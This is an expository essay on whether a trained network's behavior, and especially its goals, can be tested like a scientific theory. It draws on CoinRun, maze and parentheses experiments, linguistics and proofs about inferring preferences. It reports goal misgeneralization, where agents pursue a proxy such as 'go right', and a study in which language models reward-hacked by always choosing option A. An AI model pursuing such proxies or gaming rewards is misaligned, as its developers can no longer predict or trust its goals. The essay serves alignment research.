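# Can a trained model's behavior be treated as a testable scientific theory?

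## What it would mean for a trained model to be a theory

A neural network learns from a limited set of examples and then produces outputs for inputs that were not among them. Similarly, scientists build a theory from a limited set of observations, and the theory has consequences for cases that nobody has observed. If a trained network amounts to a theory of its training data, can anyone test it the way physicists test their theories, by working out its consequences and checking them? The answer matters most for goals and values, because developers want to know what a model will pursue in a new situation before the situation arises.

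### How training leaves things open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, because it results from adjusting the weights during training. The weights start out random. A training program gives the network an example, scores the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. In supervised learning, the score measures how close the output is to a known right answer. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in an environment such as a game, and the score is the reward those actions earn.

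Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as they want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main fine-tuning methods all work by changing the distribution of data that the model learns from. The training distribution is the population of examples from which developers draw the training data. For a spam filter, it might be all the email that passed through one company's servers in a given year. Ordinary testing uses fresh examples from the same population, so a good test result is weak evidence of how the filter will handle kinds of email that the company never received.

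In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe training as a search for weights θ that give the function f_θ a high score on the training data, and point out that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there yet give different outputs on new data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. The underlying mathematical fact is that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others.

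A network has to produce an output for every input, including inputs for which its training data did nothing to determine the output. Anything the weights determine about the model's behavior or computation on those inputs is an implicit commitment.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained on the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The game's character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few layouts. In the researchers' version, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally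 ran past it to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions in every training level and differ only when somebody moves the coin. The reward was not at fault, since the agent received it only for getting coins. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution (a policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations). A lemma in the same paper states that training in such an environment may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong objective elsewhere. The ambiguity alone does not determine which objective the agent will pursue.

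Training can also fail to rule out the wrong goal when a few levels tell the two goals apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers training sets of this kind. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a fraction α of the levels separate the goals, and training ends up within ε of the best possible average score. An agent with the wrong goal can lose nothing on the levels that don't separate the goals, and it loses at most 1 on each level that does, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the wrong-goal agent counts as a successful result of training.

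Their experiments support this. In one maze game, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. Standard training kept producing mice that went for the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, exceptions in 1% of the levels were enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved results in CoinRun, so the threshold evidently varies a lot between tasks.

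Language models show the same pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models learned to choose that position instead of the right answer. Shah and colleagues produced a milder version with a prompt alone. They gave Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model had to request the missing values from the user. When the prompt was "6 + 2", which has no missing values, Gopher still output "What's 6?"

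### Prediction, falsification and the hypotheses that survive

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, distinguished science from pseudoscience by whether a theory forbids something. He recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once without having seen the child and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper objected that Adler's theory could have explained any case, so this one did not confirm it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could look for the shift during the eclipse of 1919. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Here, a prediction is a consequence of a theory that could turn out false and that people would not have expected without the theory, and falsification is the discovery that it is false.

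"This agent pursues the coin" meets that standard, but only away from the training levels. It rules out the agent running past a coin that it could easily reach. On the training levels it rules out nothing that "this agent goes right" allows, so a million successful runs there support it over its rival no more than Adler's thousand cases supported his theory. Training does not work by falsification. A level that contradicts the wrong goal lowers the score only a little, and the cheese experiments showed that the wrong goal can persist despite this.

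Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of it. In contrastive underdetermination, more than one theory fits the same evidence. This is true of the coin experiment even after the coin has moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the agent ignored the coin and went to its original location. That explanation fits a run to the end of the level just as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall, or for the coin's old place beside it, should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

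Holist underdetermination is the problem of deciding which belief to give up when a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

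In the coin example, "the agent pursues the coin" implies "the agent will turn aside for it" only if the agent can recognize a coin away from the wall and get to it. If the agent doesn't turn aside, a defender of the hypothesis could say that it failed to recognize the coin. Under Popper's rule for such defenses, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a new auxiliary assumption is legitimate if it generates new predictions that could fail, and ad hoc if it only protects the theory. This defense can meet that standard, because it implies that the agent would go after coins in odd places after a little practice at spotting them. Shah and colleagues build a similar check into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they count it as capable if it can be tuned to do the task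 well quickly, compared with learning from scratch. The check is sensible, but it adds another auxiliary assumption, that the tuning brings out an ability without also changing the goal.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of things it postulates. The two can conflict. Postulating Neptune, for example, added an object but let astronomers avoid complicating their laws. Believing the simpler theory also requires a different justification from merely adopting it to work with. One justification for preferring simplicity is statistical. Models with many adjustable parameters can fit old data perfectly and then often do badly on new data. The Open Encyclopedia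 of Cognitive Science describes a 1973 proposal by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who used a model's fit to old data and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how well it would predict new data.

For a network, simplicity comes in at two places: researchers may prefer simple hypotheses about the network, and the learning process may itself favor simple rules. "Go right" looks simpler than "get the coin", since it requires no way of telling a coin from a saw blade, and Langosco and colleagues do expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal. The trouble is deciding what is simple for a given learner. (Formal measures, which count the bits needed to state a rule, depend on the language in which one states it.)

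Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepted any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses; the other also required proper nesting. All the networks classified strings of the training kind almost perfectly, but they split into groups on strings where the rules disagree. Increasing weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights and is often described as a push toward simplicity, moved networks with one or three layers toward counting and networks with two layers toward nesting. Someone who had decided in advance which rule was simpler, and predicted that more weight decay would favor it, would have been right for some depths and wrong for others.

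### Three questions

The coin example contains three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Is the network a theory of its data?
2. Is a claim about the network's goals a testable theory?
3. Is the method for testing that claim sound?

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) distinguishes the first two in much the same way. Comparing a network with reality measures its accuracy, while comparing it with someone's interpretation of it measures whether the interpretation is faithful. A network can do well on either comparison and badly on the other.

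The CoinRun agent shows the difference within a single system. Its actor chooses the moves, and its critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate is a claim about the world. Langosco and colleagues found that it was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the coin is somewhere else, reaching the end earns no reward, so the estimate is wrong and the network's theory is refuted. One could fairly reply that the critic was a theory only of levels with the coin at the end, and a good one. Anyone who calls a network a theory therefore has to say what the theory is supposed to cover.

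The actor's run to the right, by contrast, is not a statement, so it cannot be false. It contradicts only somebody's belief that the agent was trying to reach the coin. Surprising behavior refutes the researcher's theory of the network, but it leaves open whether the network represents the world correctly, because an agent could know exactly where every coin is and still ignore them all.

Whether the test is sound depends on a bridging assumption, a rule that links a hidden quantity, such as a goal, to something observable. An obvious one for this game is that an agent which collects moved coins is pursuing them, but coins often lie in the way of an agent that is going somewhere else. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that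 this small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had guarded against mistaking accidental collection for pursuit by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

Methods that look inside a network also need bridging assumptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research, the study of networks' internal workings, relies on core assumptions that often remain implicit, and calls for making them explicit and challenging them where necessary. Part of the difficulty is that an explanation can be sound in more than one sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as the network from explanations that match its internal steps. Li and colleagues found that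 certain attention patterns, which record how strongly a network weights each part of its input, predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule but did not reliably show what caused that behavior. When the researchers disabled the components that produced the patterns, some of those components turned out to have been suppressing the rule.

A natural way to check a method is to try it on a case where the answer is already known. Biologists study fruit flies and mice because they can breed them to carry a particular trait. AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the trait or test whether a method finds it. The parentheses networks are similar on a small scale, since their makers designed the data around two known rules and could use a separate set of strings to check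 which rule each network followed. But some of the one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed neither rule on those strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis, a shortcut they did not apply to data like the training data. Nobody had planned for this shortcut, and a method that could only answer "counting" or "nesting" would have misdescribed all of those networks.

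## Arguments for and against calling a network a theory

Linguists already judge theories of grammar by whether they correctly separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. A grammar of English should accept "The kid near the toys is tired" and reject the same sentence with "are". Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, proposed treating language networks as theories of grammar that predict which sentences speakers will find acceptable.

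Researchers get a prediction from a network by giving it the start of a sentence and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are". Baroni and colleagues did this with networks trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The networks usually gave the correct verb form a higher probability, even when other nouns came between subject and verb, and even in nonsense sentences about carrots that sing. In Italian, the network did only slightly worse than native speakers.

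### What carries the theory

Baroni treats a network's architecture (its layout before any training) as a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and the same architecture trained on Italian as one grammar in that space. This works only if the architecture itself influences what a network learns, and Baroni cites an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni to show that it does. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained four types of network on four examples, such as the input "aabaa" with the output "b". Two rules fit all four examples: "give the middle letter" and "give the third letter". For the input "aaabaaa", the first rule gives "b" and the second gives "a". Transformers strongly preferred the middle letter, as did LSTMs with an attention mechanism. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. LSTMs without attention and convolutional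 networks strongly preferred the third letter.

The general theory has to include the training recipe as well as the architecture, because the parentheses networks of Li and colleagues followed different rules when the researchers changed the weight decay. A trained network is one sample of what an architecture and a recipe produce, so a wrong prediction can count against that network alone or against the architecture and recipe behind it. If one network accepts an ungrammatical sentence, its grammar is wrong, but another run or more text might produce a better one. The failure counts against the architecture and recipe only if it recurs in run after run. The same distinction applies to claims about goals. "This agent goes right" is a claim about one set of weights. Testing "agents trained like this go right" takes many agents, because that claim is about a recipe.

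Baroni sees two obstacles to taking networks seriously as theories. One is that researchers have little commitment to any particular network, and if they don't mind which theory they are testing, no result can count against it. At a 2018 workshop on analyzing language networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a reason for preferring them. The field had switched to transformers because they did better in applications such as translation.

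The other obstacle is that a good theory should also predict new facts, while most studies check whether networks capture facts that grammarians already know. Baroni's counterexample is a study he did with Yair Lakretz and others, which found that a few units in an LSTM carried the number of a subject (singular or plural) across a sentence, while a more diffuse mechanism inferred it from nearby words. The small mechanism could hold only one number at a time. In "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", it would store the number of "kid". Matching "like" with "dogs" would then depend on the diffuse mechanism, which could wrongly use the number of "toy". The team therefore predicted more trouble with "dogs" and "like" than with "kid" and "is", although the second pair is further apart. They found this pattern in the networks and, more weakly, in people. This was a prediction in Popper's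 sense, since few people would have expected the pattern without the analysis of the network. The work took about four years, by which time many in the field considered LSTMs obsolete.

### Does training refute anything?

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that falsification happens during training itself. An architecture fixes a class of prediction rules, one for each setting of the weights. Each rule h amounts to a collection of universal statements of the form "anything with features x has the label h(x)". Training compares the rules by their empirical risk, the average error over the n training examples:

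R_n(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i, h(x_i))

Here ℓ measures how far the rule's output for x_i is from the right answer y_i. If the rule at step k is h_k and the next is h_{k+1}, Buchholz and Raidl count h_k as falsified if and only if R_n(h_{k+1}) < R_n(h_k).

This is closer to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account than to Popper's original one. Lakatos held that scientists reject a theory only when a better one is available, and that rejecting a theory is different from proving it false. Buchholz and Raidl draw further parallels between training and science. The architecture stays fixed during training, much as scientists take their instruments for granted during an experiment. Averaging over many examples prevents one bad data point from overturning a rule, which fits Popper's demand for a reproducible effect. Training also tends to end at small weights, many of them zero, which they compare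 to a scientist's preference for simple hypotheses. But they note that training differs from science in that the data are fixed and the procedure is automatic, and that it is unclear what would make a setting of the weights a bold conjecture.

A hypothesis can be testable wherever it came from, so it isn't a serious problem in itself that nobody conjectures the rules in advance. The test is weak, though, because the training program calculates h_{k+1} from the errors of h_k on certain examples, and in this account h_{k+1} is then judged on those same examples. A rule built to fit those examples is unlikely to fail. Ordinary training programs calculate a step from a small batch of examples and take it without checking whether it lowers the average error over the full data set.

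The parallel with simplicity is weaker still. Popper preferred simple hypotheses because they are easier to refute. "The law is some straight line" rules out more than "the law is some parabola or straight line". But a particular line and a particular parabola, with their coefficients fixed, are equally easy to refute, because any point off the curve refutes it. Similarly, every network in the class gives one output for each input, so a network with small weights rules out exactly as much as one with large weights. A tendency toward small weights may help explain why networks do well on new data, but Popper's reason for preferring simplicity doesn't apply to it.

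Training is therefore better described as fitting. Falsification can come afterwards, when someone runs the finished network on cases chosen because it might fail on them. Buchholz and Raidl recommend something close to this, training that keeps confronting the network with new and problematic data. A network produced by fitting is still testable, just as an equation produced by curve fitting is.

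### Explanations inside the network

Scientists expect a theory to explain things as well as predict them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They start from the idea that explaining involves compressing. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions, because the positions follow a pattern. A network that does well on new data must have picked up patterns too, and the structure it learned in training reflects them. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of the network's behavior in terms of this structure.

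A researcher's explanation of a model can be right or wrong about the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given data distribution, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. A stricter standard, causal abstraction, also requires the explanation and the model to respond alike when researchers alter the activations.

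The definition doesn't specify how to measure "closely" or how precise the match must be, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both depend on what the researcher wants the explanation for. A complete record of every multiplication in the network would match perfectly, but they reject such records as neither concise nor illuminating, so a good explanation has to be compact as well as faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a version of the "no miracles" argument to support their view that networks have the right structure inside. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument to defend scientific realism, saying that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to the network's theory of its data and then to the researcher's theory of the network. Networks make accurate predictions about new cases, so their representations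 probably correspond to real features of the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The argument's weakness is that good predictions alone don't show that a network probably has the right structure. That also depends on how common the structure was to begin with. Suppose a network with the right structure has a 90% chance of predicting well, and a network without it has a 10% chance. If one network in four has the structure, Bayes' theorem gives a successful network a 75% chance of having it. If one in a hundred does, the chance is only about 8%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know of this problem and refer readers to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids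 it.

For networks, the 10% figure is the harder one to defend. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, notes that flexible networks can learn spurious correlations or memorize their data. On the training distribution, a network that relies on an accidental regularity, as the CoinRun agent did, may do as well as one that has learned the real pattern. If both kinds have a 90% chance of success, success is no evidence of which kind a network is. Only success where the accidental regularities no longer hold supports the conclusion that a network has learned the real pattern. Researchers can check this most cleanly in artificial worlds whose laws they know, such as simulated planetary orbits.

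Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that models sometimes memorize answers or use faulty heuristics. They claim only that some models have learned genuine algorithms, and their example of a faithful explanation comes from a small network that does modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. The concession weakens the first use of the argument more than the second, because a faulty heuristic is still a real mechanism that a researcher can describe faithfully, even though it is wrong about the world.

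*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) makes an even weaker claim. It replaces an earlier argument that AI systems have representations with an argument that they have "quasi-representations", structures that would count as representations if they were about something. Its main example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather. The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that GraphCast's structures are about the weather, as they would have to be for GraphCast to be a theory of it.

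### Compactness, impossible languages and opacity

A common objection is that a theory is something people can write down, grasp and teach, and a list of millions of weights is not. Kieval refines this objection by comparing networks with linear statistical models, which can also have too many parameters for anyone to survey. Each parameter in a linear model still has a meaning, such as the effect of one variable on the outcome, but individual weights in a network generally have no such meaning.

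Baroni responds that knowledge of language may really be spread out in this way, at least for fuzzy matters such as shades of word meaning. Networks may also inspire compact theories. Optimality Theory, an influential account of grammar, grew out of ideas about how a neural network might implement linguistic constraints. The objection seems wrong about testability, because a vast lookup table can make false predictions and so can be refuted. But it seems right about usefulness, because nobody can tell what the table forbids without looking up the cases one by one. This is a serious drawback when the cases that matter, such as a model's choices in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, are ones nobody has thought to look up.

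A different objection is that networks can learn too much. Noam Chomsky argued that people have an innate language faculty that limits which human languages are possible. If so, a theory of human language should imply that children could not learn certain languages, perhaps one that forms questions by reversing the whole sentence. A network that learned such a language as easily as English would fit human language without explaining why human languages are the way they are. This objection is part of a wider dispute. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models are serious theories of human language, better than those of Chomsky's school, and Roni Katzir replied that they are poor ones. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell also argued against them in a 2025 paper, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*.

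The objection applies to the architecture and training recipe, not to a trained network as a grammar of English. The experiment with the middle and third letters partly answers it by showing that architectures favor some rules over others. Experiments would also have to test whether children favor the same rules. An architecture that could learn an impossible language, but only with far more data, would still yield a prediction about people.

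Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, suggests using networks as model learners by training them on about as much language as a child gets and testing what they can learn. He thinks it may be premature to dismiss language models, as critics often do, as models of performance (how people use language) and not of competence (the knowledge behind it), because researchers can carefully control what a network learns from. But if every architecture has biases, as Baroni argues, then a network that learns a grammatical rule from text shows only that a learner with those biases can do it. It doesn't show that a learner without any could, or that children do it the same way.

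The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks worries about opacity are often misplaced. She argues that understanding is limited mainly by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. An opaque network supported by strong independent evidence can teach scientists more than a transparent formula that fits by luck. Sullivan has also compared networks to highly simplified toy models. Kieval objects that scientists who use a toy model can say which of its parts stand for which features of the world, whereas people who use an off-the-shelf network usually only read its output.

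Kieval does accept building knowledge of the subject into the architecture as a substitute. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has components designed to make its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined). Such constraints give some reason to think the network has learned real structure, but they don't guarantee it.

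Sometimes the link between the evidence and the claim doesn't matter. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements mattered most, which led the mathematicians to a conjecture they could work on by ordinary means. Duede argues that the network's opacity was harmless because nobody had to trust the network to justify the conjecture. A claim about what a model will pursue is different because it is about the network itself and no separate proof is available, so the link between the evidence and the goal has to be sound.

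### A test with garden-path sentences

Psycholinguists have used language models as stand-ins for human readers to test surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the reader gives the word in its context. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10, so the theory predicts that the second takes ten times the effort. Researchers can't observe a reader's probabilities directly, so they use a language model's instead.

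This works fairly well for ordinary text and badly for garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and slow down sharply at "fell". They slow down much less if the sentence begins "the horse that was raced". Earlier work had found that language models predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the extra delay. Several researchers concluded that surprisal theory was wrong about these sentences and that readers must use a separate process to reanalyze them.

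The failed prediction also depended on an assumption of the kind Duhem described, that the model's probabilities match a reader's. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, gave up that assumption instead. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that reading times calculated from its surprisal came closer to those of real readers. The data covered three types of garden-path sentence, with 24 pairs of each type and between 220 and 440 readers per sentence.

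The researchers converted surprisal into milliseconds at a rate estimated from words outside the critical part of the sentence. They penalized changes in this rate during training because, without the penalty, training lowered the surprisal of ordinary words, which raised the rate and inflated the predicted delays. For each test, they held out one pair of each type and trained only on pairs that shared neither the ambiguous verb nor the critical words with the held-out pairs. The smallest GPT-2 did best. The table gives the share of the human delay that it predicted just after "remained", the word that reveals the correct reading.

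| Garden-path sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" | 7% | 73% |
| "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" | 19% | 83% |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned models also predicted the right order of difficulty for the three types, which the original model had not. Training on the first type alone raised the predicted delay for the second from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds and for the third from 18.1 to 48.9. The fine-tuned models predicted reading times for ordinary text better than the original model did, on all three collections that the researchers tried.

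A method this flexible might be able to reproduce any reading delay, so Yoshida and colleagues tested it on one that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", although surprisal theory predicts the opposite. After fine-tuning on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of the human difference, and predictions for ordinary text mostly got worse. This is some evidence that the method can't fit everything, but the researchers leave open whether more or different training data would remove the limit.

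Fine-tuning rescued surprisal theory from one argument against it by showing that a set of probabilities can account for most of the human delay. By Popper's standard, the rescue wasn't merely ad hoc, because the new model made predictions about unseen sentences, other constructions and ordinary text, any of which could have failed. But fine-tuning did not save the hypothesis that the original GPT-2 represented, which was that a network that learns to predict text will assign probabilities that match readers' expectations. It replaced the original with a model fitted to reading times, which predicts readers' behavior better but is worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 53 to 80 on one collection of stories, and its score on a test of grammar fell from 82% to 80%.

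The new model also explains less. Under the original hypothesis, readers' expectations come from the frequencies of words and patterns they have met, but the fine-tuned model got part of its expectations from the delays it was supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues warn that surprisal theory itself may be impossible to refute in practice if it requires only that some set of probabilities fits human reading, and researchers may train a network in any way they like to find one. They suggest looking for evidence that the brain represents the competing interpretations and their probabilities, or restricting the training, for example to natural text in amounts that a person might encounter. Under a text-only rule, the original GPT-2's 7% would count against surprisal theory again, unless another model trained that way did better.

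## What behavior and simplicity can prove about goals

Claims about goals can be even harder to refute than surprisal theory. Behavior depends on both an agent's goals and how it acts on them, so someone who can assume anything about how the agent acts can reconcile any behavior with any goal. Preferring the simplest explanation is also provably not enough to identify the goal.

### No free lunch

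The proof belongs to a family of results about learning without assumptions, called no-free-lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. There are k^(n−m) functions that fit what the learner has seen. At any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output, an equal share. A learner that treats all the functions as equally likely therefore has a 1/k chance of guessing the output at an unseen input, however many examples it has seen.

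In their example, n and k are both 19, and the function has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These observations fit a function that returns its input, and they fit the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, just as well. The first returns 0 for 0 and the second returns 9. Most people would guess 0, but past experience doesn't justify that guess either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole series of problems and find that meeting many simple functions leaves every possibility open for the next one. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that neural networks illustrate the problem well, because a flexible enough network has weights that fit both the training data and any prediction someone adds to it.

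Networks do predict well, so some of the assumptions in these theorems must be unrealistic. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the unrealistic assumption is the equal weighting of all functions. A function drawn at random almost certainly has no pattern, whereas real data have many. Researchers usually make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, K_L(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program in a programming language L that outputs the string x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. But at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself. No program can compute K_L for every string, so researchers estimate it with compression methods.

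A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis h a weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A learner that starts from this prior will beat chance wherever the truth is simple. Using the prior therefore assumes that the truth about the world is simple, which seems to be a good assumption for prediction.

### One behavior, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether the same assumption would let an observer work out what people want from what they do. A policy π assigns an action to each state of the world. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns the reward function into the agent's policy, p(R), and captures all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer knows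 the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states that never come up, but doesn't know p or R.

**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The ambiguity in CoinRun was milder. Moving the coin separated "get the coin" from "go right" because Langosco and colleagues could assume that the agent was fairly good at pursuing its goal. Without an assumption about the planner, an agent that runs past every coin might have the goal of getting coins but be very bad at it. Testing more levels would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in all of them.

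In a small example, Sam's cigarettes are either in a drawer or on his desk. He refrains from smoking when they are in the drawer and smokes when they are on the desk. Most people would say that he wants to stay off cigarettes but gives in to temptation. The table gives that reading and four others, all of which produce exactly the same policy.

| Reading | Planner | Rewards, drawer | Rewards, desk |
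|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Drawer: picks the higher reward. Desk: always smokes | refrain 1, smoke 0 | refrain 1, smoke 0 |
| Indifferent | Follows Sam's policy whatever the rewards | refrain 0, smoke 0 | refrain 0, smoke 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the higher reward | refrain 1, smoke 0 | refrain 0, smoke 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lower reward | refrain −1, smoke 0 | refrain 0, smoke −1 |
| Intended, negated | Drawer: picks the lower reward. Desk: always smokes | refrain −1, smoke 0 | refrain −1, smoke 0 |

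Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. On these readings, Sam wants nothing, wants whatever he does, or wants the opposite of whatever he does. The negated pair comes from flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward, which leaves the behavior of any pair unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R).

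Anyone who wants to help Sam has to choose between the readings, because a friend should hide the cigarettes under the intended reading but leave them out under the negated one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and others about a helper that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) at least half the largest possible.

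### Why simplicity doesn't pick the intended goal

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect a simplicity prior to eliminate them. In fact they are about as simple as any pair can be. Given any pair that yields π, a short program recovers π by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. A short program also turns π into each degenerate pair. The indifferent planner is just "return π", and the greedy pair's reward is "1 if the action is the one π takes, otherwise 0". Putting the two steps together, for every pair (p, R) that yields π:

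K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The constant c covers the complexity added by the two conversions. Flipping both signs also takes only a short program, so the complexity of (−p, −R) is within c of the complexity of (p, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both statements for any language in which these operations add at most c bits. Their argument that ordinary programming languages satisfy this for a small c is informal but hard to doubt, since finding the largest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. They also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a simplicity prior would favor the wrong answer. Their evidence is that an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational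 also vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The proved part is weaker than it sounds, because "within c" can still let a simplicity prior strongly favor a goal over its opposite, or the reverse. Under such a prior, a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. But the prior would favor whichever pair the language happened to express more briefly, and nothing about Sam determines which pair that is.

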